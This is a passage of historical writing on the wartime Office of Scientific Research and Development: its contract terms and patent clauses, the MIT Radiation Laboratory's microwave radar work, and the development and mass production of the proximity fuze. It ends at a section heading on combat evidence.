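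Some contractors built equipment in addition to writing reports. Caltech, OSRD's main center for rocket research, ended up making thousands of rocket motors, and many other institutions built equipment for the field in "crash programs." When a device was ready for trials, OSRD's Engineering and Transition Office looked for a manufacturer to build enough units for the trials, from a single radar set to several thousand rockets.

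### Costs and overhead

OSRD wrote its contracts on the principle that the contractor should neither gain nor lose. Geiger explains in *Origins of the Federal Research Economy* that universities got back their direct costs and some allowance for overhead. Direct costs, such as an oscilloscope bought for a project, were easy to identify. For overhead, NDRC adopted standard rates of 50 percent of labor costs for universities and 100 percent for industrial firms.

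Suppose a six-month project needs $20,000 for salaries and wages and $8,000 for instruments, materials and travel. A university would receive $28,000 for these direct costs and $10,000 for overhead, or $38,000 in all. A firm with the same expenses would receive $28,000 plus $20,000 for overhead, or $48,000. If either spent another $5,000 on instruments, it would get the $5,000 back but no additional overhead, because the overhead rate applied only to salaries and wages.

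The university would make $3,000 if the project's fair share of general expenses, such as heating, bookkeeping and the library, came to $7,000, and lose $2,000 if it came to $12,000. A flat rate can satisfy a rule of no gain and no loss only on average, and it tends to overpay the largest contractors, because expenses such as the president's salary and the library don't grow in proportion to payroll. At 50 percent, a university with a $2 million payroll for war research would collect $1 million in overhead.

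OSRD dealt with this problem by paying universities on a sliding scale, so that the overhead rate fell as an institution took on more contracts. Firms usually had cost accounts detailed enough to identify OSRD's share of their general expenses, so the agency began to reimburse that share instead of paying a flat percentage. When its accountants reviewed the largest contractors after the war, they found that about half had received too much for overhead, 10 percent had received too little, and 40 percent had broken even.

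The errors therefore mostly favored the contractors. Gross and Sampat think the rates were deliberately generous, to make it worthwhile for institutions to lend out their best people. They also argue that in a crisis, spending too much on research does less harm than spending too little. That is a good reason to start with simple, generous rates but a weaker one to keep them once the accounts show what the work costs, and OSRD was right to revise them.

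### The patent dispute

Contracts offered generous overhead, but industrial firms also wanted to know who would own the inventions. Under NDRC's first patent clause, the committee alone decided whether to file a patent application on an invention made under a contract, who would hold title, and who could use it. The reasoning was that the public should own the results of research it had paid for, but several firms refused to sign.

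Stewart gave a sympathetic account of their objections. NDRC wanted companies "to take their best men off their own problems" and assign them to the government's problems at cost. The companies had often spent years, and much of their own money, learning how to do the work. They might have made some of the inventions anyway in the course of business, and others were small adaptations of their earlier inventions. A company that signed could be barred from using its own engineers' invention while the government licensed it to a competitor.

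The objection was strongest for a firm that brought long experience to a problem close to its regular business. It was much weaker where the government had paid for the building, instruments and staff training. After long negotiations, NDRC adopted two clauses that roughly reflected this difference.

The new clause, called the long form because of its length, gave the contractor the first right to patent. The government received an irrevocable, royalty-free license to make and use the invention for defense. NDRC had tried to get a license for every government purpose and failed. The contractor also had to report all its inventions before the final settlement of the contract. The great majority of industrial contractors worked under the long form. The short form, a version of the original clause, let the government decide who owned an invention.

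To compare them, suppose an instrument company working on breathing equipment for pilots invents an oxygen sensor that hospitals could also use.

| | Long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to patent the sensor? | The company has first choice | The government |
| Who holds title? | The company, if it files | Normally the government |
| Can the Army and Navy use it? | Yes, without paying a royalty | Yes, without paying a royalty |
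| Can a civilian government hospital use it free of charge? | No, the license covers only defense | Yes, if the government holds title |
| Can the company sell it to private hospitals? | Yes | Only on terms the government allows |
| Who can license competitors or shut them out? | The company | The government |

If the company working under the long form decides the sensor is not worth patenting, the government can file for a patent instead. The company then gets a free license to sell the sensor but cannot stop others from selling it. The patent act of 1910 also narrowed the gap in the government's license by letting a civilian government hospital use the sensor without a license and pay compensation if the company sued. So the firms' victory on this point would have cost the government some money but would not have prevented it from using the invention.

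OSRD used the short form for the big university laboratories, including those for radar at MIT, rockets at Caltech and submarine detection at Columbia. It also used the short form for medical contracts, though CMR made exceptions when it badly needed a particular firm. This caused little argument because medical researchers already disapproved of patenting. The atomic contracts began under the long form, and OSRD converted them to the short form once a bomb looked possible.

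Some New Deal Democrats disliked letting companies patent what taxpayers had paid for. Bush replied that the firms would not otherwise cooperate and that the military license was sufficient for the war. Firms had refused to sign, which was good evidence for his first point. He was probably right on the second too, but only as far as the war was concerned. The long form determined who could build a sensor for a bomber, but it did not limit what the company could charge for the same sensor in 1950.

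### Draft boards, secrecy and liaison officers

Baxter writes that manpower, not money, limited OSRD in the long run. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, its research had already involved 78 percent of the leading physicists listed in the directory *American Men of Science* and 52 percent of the leading chemists. Laboratories then had to find younger staff while the armed forces were drafting men of the same age.

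An OSRD contract did not exempt anyone from the draft. The Selective Service Act of 1940 prohibited deferments for whole occupations or for everyone at a particular institution. Local boards judged each man separately, and his employer had to persuade them that his civilian work was necessary. War research made that easier, but board members had no particular reason to understand what a young physicist did, and secrecy limited what his employer could tell them. OSRD eventually set up a Scientific Personnel Office, which spent much of its time on deferments for its own employees and those of its contractors. The office could argue for a deferment but could not overrule a draft board.

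In return, contractors accepted a level of secrecy that was new to most universities. Armed guards appeared on campuses. Before people could start work for NDRC, government investigators had to check them, and they had to take an oath and sign a statement that they had read the Espionage Act. Even then, they were entitled only to the classified information they needed for their own jobs. This made research harder to coordinate, because a scientist in one division might never learn that someone in another had solved a similar problem. NDRC reduced the difficulty by letting related divisions share members. CMR, which had more freedom, circulated nonconfidential progress reports and brought investigators together at meetings.

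The Army, the Navy or both assigned at least one liaison officer to each project. Stewart described the officer's job as hurrying the project along from its start until the service was buying the device in quantity. The officer told scientists what the service needed, arranged tests and helped move a finished design toward a factory. Scientists also needed permission to use military equipment in their experiments, such as an airplane, a blimp or a submarine.

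How well this worked depended heavily on the officer. Baxter gives the example of a scientist assigned to aerial gunnery, who might not know that one Navy bureau was responsible for gun turrets and another for the sights. By the time he found the right people, one might have left for sea duty and another for Europe. Gross and Sampat report that OSRD never fully solved this turnover problem, although contacts at several levels of the services helped. A contract also could not make a service want help. The Army's Ordnance Department, for example, had little interest in NDRC's assistance with tanks.

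### The size of the agency

OSRD spent $6.2 million in fiscal year 1940–41, $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. The last figure is about sixteen times what the whole Navy spent on research and development in fiscal 1940. The growth began before the United States entered the war. In April 1941 Bush's office estimated it would need $11 million for the coming year, and by August it had raised the estimate to almost $26 million.

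By mid-1946, OSRD had spent more than $536 million, which Gross and Sampat put at over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. It had made more than 2,500 contracts, including about 1,500 by NDRC, 570 by CMR and roughly 100 for atomic research. The average contract was worth a little over $200,000, but sizes varied widely. CMR had about a tenth of NDRC's budget, and radar and rockets took the largest shares of NDRC's. The Harvard Crimson's *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research* reported in March 1944 that about 205 industrial organizations and 124 academic institutions were taking part.

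OSRD stayed small. At its peak it had 1,500 personnel, of whom 850 were full-time paid employees. Tens of thousands of scientists around the country worked on its projects but drew their salaries from universities and firms.

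## Radar at the MIT Radiation Laboratory, 1940 to 1945

OSRD's largest contractor was the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stewart's administrative history puts the agency's commitments to MIT at $106.8 million, and 94 percent of that, about $100 million, paid for the Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar. This was nearly a fifth of everything OSRD spent. The Radiation Laboratory was a central laboratory, with researchers from many institutions on one campus. It grew from about twenty scientists in November 1940 to almost 4,000 employees by August 1945.

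Guerlac's *Radar in World War II* follows the work from research through production to military use. As the laboratory's own historian, Guerlac had access to its files but was also writing about his colleagues. The Scientist's *Detecting Radar's Development* reports that his history was not published after the war as planned because some inventors feared for their patent rights.

### Why short waves mattered

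A radar set sends out a very short pulse of radio waves and picks up the echo. The delay between the pulse and the echo gives the distance. The pulse travels about 328 yards in a millionth of a second, so the echo from an aircraft 1,000 yards away returns after about six millionths of a second. To find the direction, the operator turns the antenna, which concentrates the waves into a beam, until the echo is strongest.

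The width of this beam depends on the wavelength and the size of the antenna. For a dish, a good approximation is:

beam width in degrees ≈ 70 × wavelength ÷ width of the dish

At a wavelength of 10 centimeters, a dish 1 meter across gives a beam 7 degrees wide (70 × 0.1 ÷ 1). Much of the radar in use in 1940 worked at around 1.5 meters. At that wavelength, a 7-degree beam needs an antenna 15 meters across, which no fighter plane could carry. Even a 7-degree beam is more than a mile wide ten miles away, and two bombers flying side by side within it appear as a single echo.

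According to Baxter, a narrow beam is also harder to jam, and it picks up fewer stray reflections from the ground and the sea, so enemy aircraft have more trouble approaching undetected at low altitude.

Radar engineers in several countries understood this before the war. The Army's Signal Corps experimented with waves of a few centimeters in the early 1930s, but it could detect ships no more than 3,000 feet away and turned to longer waves. The Navy installed a 1.5-meter set on the battleship *New York* in December 1938. Engineers lacked a tube that could produce strong microwaves, as these very short radio waves are called. According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar*, an official report from 1945, the generators available before the war produced at most about a hundredth of the necessary power.

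### The magnetron and the Tizard mission

John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, solved the problem in February 1940 with the cavity magnetron. Their group was working for the Admiralty, which ran the British navy. In the device, a magnet bends a stream of electrons into a circular path inside a copper block, past the openings of several hollow chambers. The electrons set off electrical oscillations in the chambers, much as air blown across the mouth of a bottle produces a note, and the size of the chambers largely determines the wavelength. The best American tube produced roughly one watt at 10 centimeters, while a British magnetron that Bell Telephone Laboratories tested that autumn produced about 15,000 watts.

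A British mission led by Sir Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the Ministry of Aircraft Production, brought the magnetron to the United States in September 1940. Britain was offering its military secrets in exchange for American ones. On the last weekend of the month, two members of the mission, John Cockcroft and Edward Bowen, showed the magnetron to members of NDRC's Microwave Committee while staying with its chairman, Alfred Loomis, a lawyer turned physicist who had a private laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York. Most of the other committee members came from large electrical companies. The committee had spent the summer studying microwave radar and had found it promising, except that it lacked a power source.

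The British visitors also urged NDRC to specialize in microwaves and to build a large laboratory staffed from both universities and industry, like three that the British government ran. The Radiation Laboratory, the best-known laboratory of the American contract system, was therefore partly modeled on state laboratories.

### Setting up at MIT

On October 18, 1940, the Microwave Committee adopted three projects. The most urgent was a radar set that a night fighter could carry to find bombers. The others were a radar set to aim antiaircraft guns and a long-range navigation system that Loomis had proposed. The committee also voted unanimously to recommend a laboratory at MIT.

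Besides Bolling Field, NDRC had considered using a laboratory owned by Bush's Carnegie Institution or renting space at Bell Labs. According to Baxter, NDRC had a legal reason to involve an outside institution, because its founding order did not let it build and run its own laboratories, although the aeronautics committee could. NDRC decided academic scientists would be easier to assemble at a university than at a company. MIT was close to the sea and to Boston's airport, and nearly twenty of its staff already worked on microwaves.

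MIT was also well connected through Compton, Bush, and Edward Bowles, an MIT professor who was the Microwave Committee's secretary. Compton had reservations about taking the laboratory and stayed out of the formal decision. The technical case for MIT was good, but no other university had a chance to compete for the contract.

NDRC initially approved $455,000. Research started on November 10, 1940, although NDRC and MIT did not sign the contract until February. The name "Radiation Laboratory" helped hide the work on radar because it suggested nuclear physics, the subject of Ernest Lawrence's laboratory of the same name at Berkeley. Lawrence recruited many of the first staff. He looked for physicists who had built particle accelerators, because they knew how to handle powerful high-frequency currents. Few of his recruits had worked on radar. Lee DuBridge of the University of Rochester, one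 of the recruits, became the director.

The group had its first set working on the roof of an MIT building on January 4, 1941, and got echoes from the Boston skyline across the river. Aircraft were harder to detect. On February 7, during a gloomy meeting of the Microwave Committee in Washington, someone telephoned from Cambridge to report that the set had followed a small plane for two and a half miles. That spring, a set in a test aircraft detected a surfaced submarine three miles away, which none of the three original projects had aimed to do. When German submarines became a greater danger than night bombers later that year, DuBridge moved people from the night-fighter project to submarine detection.

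The laboratory had about 450 employees at the start of 1942 and more than 1,700 at the end of that year. Guerlac counts 3,897 at the peak, including 1,189 scientists and engineers. The staff eventually included people from 69 academic institutions.

A separate group worked on countermeasures, the detection and jamming of enemy radar. It began at MIT soon after Pearl Harbor under Frederick Terman of Stanford. Gross and Sampat explain that OSRD soon moved the group to Harvard because its aims, staff, culture and security rules differed from those of the Radiation Laboratory. There it became the Radio Research Laboratory, with its own contract and about 800 people at its peak. By 1945 the armed services had bought $300 million worth of jamming equipment, about a tenth of what they spent on radar.

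### The SCR-584 from the roof to the front

The second of the three projects became the SCR-584, a radar set that aimed antiaircraft guns. When the Army began working on radar, its gunners found aircraft at night with listening horns and searchlights. Because sound travels slowly, the horns pointed to where an aircraft had been several seconds earlier. The Army's first gun-aiming radar was better, but its wavelength of about 1.5 meters made it too inaccurate to direct guns well.

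British and Canadian engineers were designing a microwave radar that operators would steer by hand. The Radiation Laboratory decided to build one that would follow an aircraft automatically, using conical scanning, a method Loomis had suggested. The beam points slightly to one side of the dish's axis and rotates rapidly around that axis. If the aircraft is straight ahead of the dish, the echo stays equally strong throughout each rotation. If the aircraft moves to the left, the echo becomes stronger whenever the beam swings left, and motors turn the dish left until the difference disappears.

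This let the set measure direction much more finely than the width of its beam. The dish was 6 feet (1.8 meters) across and used a 10-centimeter wave, so the formula gives a beam just under 4 degrees wide. In Army tests, the set found the direction of an aircraft to within about 0.06 degrees, or 55 feet at ten miles.

On May 31, 1941, a trial radar on an MIT roof tracked a light plane without anyone steering the antenna. The team then put the equipment in a truck for more experiments. In February 1942, the Army's Coast Artillery Board tested the radar at Fort Monroe, Virginia, together with a new electronic computer from Bell Labs that calculated where to aim guns so that their shells would meet the aircraft. The board judged the radar better than anything else it had tested for the purpose. On April 2 the Army ordered 1,256 sets and later raised the order to nearly 1,700.

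General Electric turned the experimental truck into a design for mass production and, along with Westinghouse, built the sets. The first SCR-584 reached the Army in May 1943, and the radar was first used in combat at Anzio, Italy, in February 1944. The order had come ten months after the roof test, and combat use followed twenty-two months after the order.

### Why drawings were not enough

The laboratory at first expected to give manufacturers working models and leave production to them. Gross and Sampat use Guerlac's account to explain why this failed. Few companies had the experience or facilities to make microwave equipment, and those that did were busy with other war orders. Hundreds of subcontractors also had to learn the techniques, train their engineers and obtain special tools and test instruments. For example, a maker of automobile locks became the military's supplier of parts for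 waveguides, the hollow metal pipes that carry microwaves between the antenna and the rest of the set.

Microwave radar was also harder to manufacture than ordinary radio, for which a wiring diagram contains most of what a competent factory needs. At a wavelength of 10 centimeters, the shape of the metal is part of the circuit, and a small error in a pipe or joint can reflect power back toward the transmitter. So a factory could copy a prototype carefully and still produce a set that worked badly.

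The laboratory and the companies gradually found a better method, in which a company sent engineers to MIT to learn about the device and make the production drawings themselves. The engineers then built and tested prototypes before setting up a production line. People from the company, the laboratory and the Army or Navy met often to settle the design, the schedule and the choice of subcontractors. In the last years of the war, the company's engineers often joined a project at the beginning, and the researchers stayed with it until the factory was running. This took much of the researchers' time. By 1943, much of the laboratory's work had shifted from research to engineering, production and helping the forces use the equipment.

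The laboratory had a model shop, the Research Construction Company, which built small numbers of radar sets by hand when the forces could not wait for a factory. Ten days after Pearl Harbor, the Signal Corps asked the laboratory for fifty sets to watch over harbors. Five of them went with the American forces that invaded North Africa in November 1942 and became the first microwave ground radar used in combat. In 1943 General Electric received an order for 100 large early-warning sets but did not expect to deliver any before 1945. The laboratory built five by hand, the only ones the forces had during the war.

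Very little of the services' radar was handmade, however. Baxter reports that the laboratory and its model shop had supplied $25 million worth by July 1945, less than 1 percent of the $3 billion worth delivered. Private companies made nearly all the rest.

After Pearl Harbor, some company representatives on the Microwave Committee opposed expanding the laboratory, arguing that it was intruding on industry's business and was not set up for engineering. Loomis replied that the laboratory had to follow its designs through to use. The committee sided with him and recommended increasing the technical staff several times over. The experience with manufacturers suggests that he was right, though the companies had reason to worry about a competitor fully funded by the government.

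The laboratory had less influence over what happened after delivery. It sent staff to bases and battlefronts to install sets and train operators, and kept about 100 people at a branch in England. But one of the five handmade early-warning sets spent months in crates on the Pacific island of Saipan in 1944 because the commanders there had little interest in installing it. That November, Japanese aircraft flew in beneath the existing radar and began a series of raids that destroyed eleven B-29 bombers and killed 45 Americans. The early-warning set was not fully working until January 1945.

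### Results, and who deserves the credit

The laboratory and its partners developed about 150 kinds of radar. Equipment designed at the laboratory accounted for 48 percent of the roughly $2.8 billion the United States spent on radar during the war. These figures reflect the services' demand for the equipment rather than its contribution to winning the war.

The SCR-584's best-known success came against the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb that Germany began launching at London in June 1944. In mid-July, the British moved their antiaircraft guns to the coast. In the first week there, the guns destroyed 17 percent of the V-1s that came within range, and by the last week of August they were destroying 74 percent. Guerlac counts 1,286 V-1s shot down by guns in six weeks.

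The radar accounts for only part of this improvement. Bell Labs' computer aimed the guns, and another OSRD group had developed the proximity fuzes in the shells. The guns were also in a better position, and their crews, most of them British, were gaining practice every day. Because these changes all came within a few weeks, nobody can say how many V-1s the SCR-584 would have stopped by itself. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy reports, however, that it proved handier than the equivalent British set, and that the head of Britain's antiaircraft defenses asked for every one the Americans could spare.

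Microwave radar also helped against submarines. In January and February 1942, Army aircraft without radar flew 8,000 hours off the American coast and attacked only four U-boats. On the night of April 1, a bomber with one of the laboratory's handmade sets found a U-boat from eleven miles away and bombed it. Submarine crews had receivers that warned them of the older 1.5-meter radar but could not detect 10-centimeter waves. In May 1943 the Allies sank forty-one U-boats, and Germany withdrew its submarines from the North Atlantic. By then the Allies also had long-range aircraft covering the middle of the ocean and several other new weapons.

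Bombing radar was less clearly successful. The laboratory's H2X, which operated at a wavelength of 3 centimeters, let American bombers attack through cloud, and from November 1943 they flew on many days when they would otherwise have been grounded. Roughly half of the bombs aimed with it fell more than two miles from the target, but air commanders thought this was better than not bombing at all.

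Britain contributed much more than the magnetron. Edward Bowen joined the laboratory and wrote the specifications for its night-fighter radar, and H2X was a sharper version of the British H2S. Bell Labs designed the computer for the guns and engineered the first night-fighter and patrol-plane sets for production. The Joint Board found it "often difficult to say" whether a set was mainly the work of a company, a military laboratory or an NDRC contractor. The Radiation Laboratory's most distinctive achievement was probably developing so many different microwave sets so quickly and then helping with their production and use.

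### How private was it?

DuBridge (1946), in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*, described his laboratory as "a quasi-governmental agency." The government paid for all the laboratory's research and, under the short form of OSRD's patent clause, normally owned the resulting inventions. It could have closed the laboratory by not renewing the contract. The Army and Navy provided the aircraft for flight tests and kept permanent offices on the site, and by early 1945 about fifty officers visited on an average day. The catalog entry *Office of Scientific Research and Development* lists the laboratory's correspondence, committee minutes and invention reports among the agency's federal records. The countermeasures laboratory's reference collection also became government property. According to *A University's War Contract Records*, OSRD transferred it to the Navy, which lent it to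 the university.

Officials left the laboratory to manage its own research. DuBridge and a steering committee of about twenty people, only a few of them from MIT, chose among competing projects after consulting the services. MIT looked after the buildings, security and accounts. The staff tried to work out what equipment the services would need before they asked for it, and often had to persuade officers that they needed it.

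Draft officials also treated the staff as civilians. In the spring of 1944, the head of the draft in Massachusetts demanded fifty men from the laboratory. Compton protested to the Under Secretary of War that morale had reached "an all-time low," and the laboratory kept the men only after Bush intervened. This suggests that the government had not fully absorbed the laboratory, since its contractor had to plead with one department to keep staff paid by another.

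In practice, the laboratory was more like a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory than a professor's project on a six-month contract. It had no money or product of its own, so its independence came from its management and its employees' freedom to leave. NDRC created it as a new organization rather than taking over a private one, so no shareholders lost a business and the companies kept their own laboratories.

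### The British state laboratory

Britain's closest equivalent was the Telecommunications Research Establishment, which belonged to the Ministry of Aircraft Production. State ownership did not prevent fast or original work on radar in Britain. The government had paid for radar research since 1935, and by March 1938 it had five warning stations guarding the approaches to London. In August 1939 the Air Ministry asked for thirty airborne radar sets within a month, and technicians had installed all of them by the end of September.

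The closest thing to a direct test came in June 1941, when the Radiation Laboratory sent a night-fighter radar to England to be compared with the British model. Baxter reports that the two performed about equally well. The American set had a stronger transmitter and the British one a more sensitive receiver, and engineers got good results by combining them. This was impressive for a laboratory only seven months old, but the laboratory had started with a British magnetron and Edward Bowen's specifications.

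Bush thought the American system was better organized. In his foreword to Baxter's book, he describes British research as "fragmented into many groups" and complains that Churchill interfered in it, while Roosevelt left OSRD alone. But he attributes the interference partly to Churchill's personality, and a prime minister with strong opinions could have interfered with contractors too. The differences in gun-aiming radar don't show which system was better either, because the British and Canadians chose a simpler design that they hoped to have in use by 1942, while the Americans accepted a longer wait for automatic tracking.

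The comparison is good evidence that a government can get excellent wartime research from a laboratory it owns. It can't show which arrangement was more efficient, because the two laboratories didn't work independently. They exchanged designs and staff, and in July 1941 the British laboratory sent Denis Robinson to Cambridge to ask the Americans to concentrate on submarines. Britain also had a five-year head start, while the United States had much more industry and was not being bombed. The British program also didn't rely solely on state laboratories, since its most important invention came from a university.

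The US government's own radar laboratories grew alongside the one at MIT. The Naval Research Laboratory's radar section reached 600 people, and the Signal Corps' main radar laboratory, in New Jersey, passed 3,000. They concentrated on getting long-wave equipment into service quickly, while NDRC took on the more speculative microwave research. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, thirteen months after the Radiation Laboratory began work, all the radar that American forces had in service was long-wave.

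## The proximity fuze, 1940 to 1945

Radar helped antiaircraft gunners aim, but the shell also had to explode at the right moment. Direct hits on aircraft were rare, so gunners tried to burst shells close enough for the fragments to damage them. The crew predicted how long the shell would take to reach the aircraft and set a time fuze to match before firing.

If a shell nears an aircraft at 500 meters per second and its time fuze is off by 0.1 second, it bursts 50 meters from the intended point. The proximity fuze for the Navy's 5-inch guns went off within about 70 feet (21 meters) of an aircraft, according to *APL and the VT Fuze*, a 1962 history by Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that developed the fuze. To burst that close at the same speed, a time fuze had to be accurate to about 0.04 second, and the pilot had to keep flying as the gunners had predicted.

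The idea of a fuze that detects its own target was old. The Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, a collection of reports from the 1940s, notes that inventors in several countries held patents on such fuzes and that German engineers worked on them from the early 1930s until the end of the war. British scientists had promising fuze designs for bombs and rockets, which the Tizard mission described to the Americans, but they doubted that anyone could make a fuze tough enough to be fired from a gun before the war ended.

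### Inside the fuze

The fuze was a tiny radio set in the nose of the shell, and firing the gun switched it on. The first fuzes used ordinary dry batteries, which deteriorated after several months in tropical heat. Later models used a battery that produced no current until the gun was fired, so it did not run down in storage. The shock of firing broke a glass capsule of liquid inside the battery, and the spin of the shell spread the liquid between its plates.

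The fuze then sent out continuous radio waves, with the metal body of the shell as its antenna. A nearby aircraft reflected some of these waves back. As the distance shrank, the reflected wave alternately strengthened and weakened the signal in the fuze, going through one full cycle each time the shell came half a wavelength closer. This produced a ripple with a frequency of:

ripple frequency = 2 × closing speed ÷ wavelength

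At a wavelength of 3 meters and a closing speed of 500 meters per second, the ripple has a frequency of about 333 cycles per second. An amplifier boosted signals around this frequency, and the ripple grew stronger as the shell approached its target. When the ripple reached a set strength, it tripped a thyratron, a gas-filled tube that acts as a switch. The thyratron released a stored electric charge into a detonator, which set off the shell.

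A bursting shell throws most of its fragments sideways, so it works best if it explodes when the aircraft is alongside. Using the shell as the antenna helped, because such an antenna is most sensitive to the sides and least sensitive straight ahead.

The fuze also had to be safe for the gun crew. In the first model, a small clock kept the fuze from working for the first 0.3 to 0.5 second of flight. Later models had a mercury switch, which short-circuited the detonator until the shell's spin forced the mercury out through a porous wall. The laboratory's standard was no more than one burst at the muzzle in a million rounds.

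The vacuum tubes were the hardest part. A 5-inch gun accelerated its shell at about 20,000 times the force of gravity, so a one-gram part pressed on its support as if it weighed 20 kilograms. The shell also spun more than 400 times a second. Ordinary radio tubes were made of thin glass and fine wire. The smallest ones on sale were made for hearing aids and were not designed to withstand being fired from a gun.

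### Section T at the Carnegie Institution

In August 1940 NDRC gave the problem to a new section under Merle Tuve, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution's Department of Terrestrial Magnetism in Washington. It was called Section T, after Tuve's initial. The work started at the Carnegie Institution, which Bush headed. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which bought guns and ammunition, ranked the fuze above everything else it had asked NDRC to investigate.

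Tuve had groups work on several kinds of fuze at once, before it was clear which was best. One group tried photoelectric cells, which would react to an aircraft's effect on the light. Others tried sound, static electricity, radio, and a system in which operators on the ground would detonate the shell by remote control. The photoelectric fuze got furthest of the alternatives to radio, but it needed daylight. By spring 1941 the radio fuze looked most promising for shells, and Section T dropped the rest.

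In Porter's *Recollections on the Development of Radio-Controlled Proximity Fuzes*, an early member of the section describes dropping hearing-aid tubes to see what broke and finding them surprisingly strong in some directions. The physicists then made a gun out of gas pipe, set it up in a farmyard and fired tubes straight up so that the shells would land in the same field. They dug the shells out with posthole diggers and took them apart. A stress engineer who had last consulted on the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge worked out how to calculate whether a tube's internal structure would hold.

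In late April 1941, listeners on the ground heard a radio transmitter working throughout its flight from a 37-millimeter gun. By September, a complete fuze had worked at the end of its flight, but many others went off early. The vibration of two filaments in one tube turned out to produce a false ripple, so the section switched to a tube with a single filament. On January 29, 1942, 52 percent of a batch fired from a 5-inch gun burst correctly as they neared the water after a five-mile flight. The Navy immediately ordered pilot production, although nearly half the fuzes had failed.

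This was a sensible gamble, because a shell with a 50 percent chance of bursting in the right place was much better than one that nearly always burst in the wrong place, and the section could keep improving the fuze while factories learned to make it. The Navy had been far less willing to spend money testing its magnetic torpedo exploder, which was supposed to go off beneath a ship. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes a two-shot trial, apparently kept that small to save expensive torpedoes and target ships, and calls the first two years of the war the exploder's real test period.

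Tuve also wanted officers involved in the work every day. In September 1941 he asked for "constant and unsolicited" advice from experienced officers and wrote that it was absurd to expect civilians to foresee every difficulty with a new weapon. The Navy's main representative was Commander William Parsons, an ordnance expert. Tuve later said that Parsons's participation convinced people the project wasn't "just a silly exercise invented by some civilians."

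The naval historian Dean Allard quotes these remarks in *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze*. He attributes the section's success to this close contact with the Navy, its control of everything from research to quality inspection, and its technical leaders' authority to spend money. His explanation is plausible, but he published it in the laboratory's own journal, and much of his evidence comes from interviews with its leaders.

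### The move to Johns Hopkins

By early 1942 Section T had outgrown the Carnegie Institution. The fuze was so complicated that factories would need constant supervision. The Bureau of Ordnance did not have the facilities to provide it, so it asked the section to take on quality control as well as development. OSRD moved the section out of NDRC and directly under Bush. On March 10, 1942, OSRD signed a contract with Johns Hopkins University for laboratory space, equipment, a test site and more staff.

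The university leased a garage in Silver Spring, Maryland, and the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) began work there in May. Tuve remained in charge. D. Luke Hopkins, a university trustee, handled the university's side and defined the university's purpose as making sure the job went smoothly and efficiently. The staff grew from 100 in 1942 to 700 in 1944, growth that would probably have been impossible under the earlier arrangement, according to the laboratory's history. As at MIT, the university employed people and managed property for the program but did not set its goals.

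Test firing grew with the staff. Porter recalls that crews often fired and recovered more than 600 shells a day, with a record of 785 fired and 770 recovered. The staff could change a fuze and test the new version in two days. They examined a batch returned from the test field and telephoned the change to the assembly line in Cincinnati. The factory made new fuzes the next day and shipped them to Washington by rail, and crews then fired them at the test field.

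In April 1942, gunners fired fuzed shells at a full-size model aircraft hanging from a balloon. In the final trial, on August 12, the cruiser *Cleveland* fired at radio-controlled aircraft over Chesapeake Bay. Captain Linwood Howeth, who was aboard, writes in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) that four bursts destroyed all three available targets early on the first day. Porter remembers the shooting continuing into a second morning and using fewer than a dozen fuzes. The fuze worked in both accounts, but a trial against three slow targets could not show how it would perform in battle.

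### Paying for 22 million fuzes

The Bureau of Ordnance contacted its first manufacturer, the Crosley Corporation, in the fall of 1941, before the fuze was reliable. Crosley was a Cincinnati radio maker with experience in mass production. The Bureau ordered 500 fuzes that December. Crosley's engineers worked under Section T's technical supervision. The first fuzes to pass inspection came off the line in September 1942.

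RCA joined that fall to make a smaller version for the British Navy, and Eastman Kodak followed early in 1943. Both companies had trouble. In hot weather the wax holding the parts in place softened, and air friction melted a soldered joint at the tip of the shell. A safety device that had passed its tests at higher spin rates failed at the lower rates British guns produced. An emergency program that summer got the British fuze into satisfactory production by September.

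Tuve used parallel designs for manufacturing as well as for research. In a September 1944 letter, he explained that Section T had put five companies to work on rugged tubes and that all five designs had worked in fuzes, with differences appearing only in the factories. One company never got beyond laboratory production despite two years of expensive pilot lines. Another reached 4,000 tubes a day and a third 20,000, while a fourth made two million tubes so uneven in quality that the program set them aside. The remaining company was making 260,000 a day. Howeth identifies Sylvania as the only firm that could combine quality with quantity.

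If the government had chosen one tube maker in 1941 based on its prototypes, it would have had an 80% chance of picking the wrong one. Paying all five wasted money on four of them, but the waste was small compared with the harm of having no fuzes.

According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, 87 firms worked on the fuze in 110 factories. Five of them, Crosley, RCA, Eastman Kodak, Sylvania and McQuay-Norris, ran the major assembly plants, and more than 2,000 suppliers and subsuppliers provided parts. Crosley made 5.2 million fuzes, or 24 percent of the total.

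| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzes made per day | 500 (fall 1942) | about 70,000 (summer 1945) |
| Cost per fuze | $732 (1942) | $18 (1945) |
| Cost per tube | $5.05 (1942) | $0.40 (1945) |
| Fuzes that worked when new | 52 percent (test, January 1942) | 70 to 80 percent (postwar Navy report) |

The factories made 22,073,481 fuzes by August 14, 1945. According to the laboratory's yearly figures, they made about 1.3 million of these by the end of 1943 and 8.3 million in 1944, so more than half came in the last seven and a half months of the war. Many were never fired, and the Army had a large stock left over.

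Howeth puts the cost of the fuzes at about $1,010 million, or roughly $46 each, which is nearly twice OSRD's total spending. The Navy and the Army bought the fuzes, so most of this money did not pass through OSRD research contracts. OSRD paid for the design and for a laboratory that told the manufacturers how to make them. Admiral George Hussey of the Bureau of Ordnance took what Allard calls a risk on an $85 million production contract.

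Unusually for ammunition, the services paid for every fuze made to the current specifications, whether or not it worked. No one could write a specification that guaranteed a fuze would work in service, because laboratory tests and test firings did not reproduce every condition it would meet. Like the performance clause in OSRD's research contracts, these terms left the risk of failure with the government. To protect itself, the government relied on APL's inspection and test firing. In the fall of 1942, for example, the Navy flew a tenth of each day's fuzes from an ammunition depot in California back to Virginia to test them.

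Proximity fuzes were less reliable than the mechanical time fuzes they replaced, which worked about 90 to 95 percent of the time. Proximity fuzes sometimes went off early, waves could trigger them when gunners fired low over the sea, and damp ruined many in storage. But a time fuze could work exactly as set and still burst too far from the aircraft, so the only fair comparison is how many aircraft each kind brought down.

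### Evidence from combat

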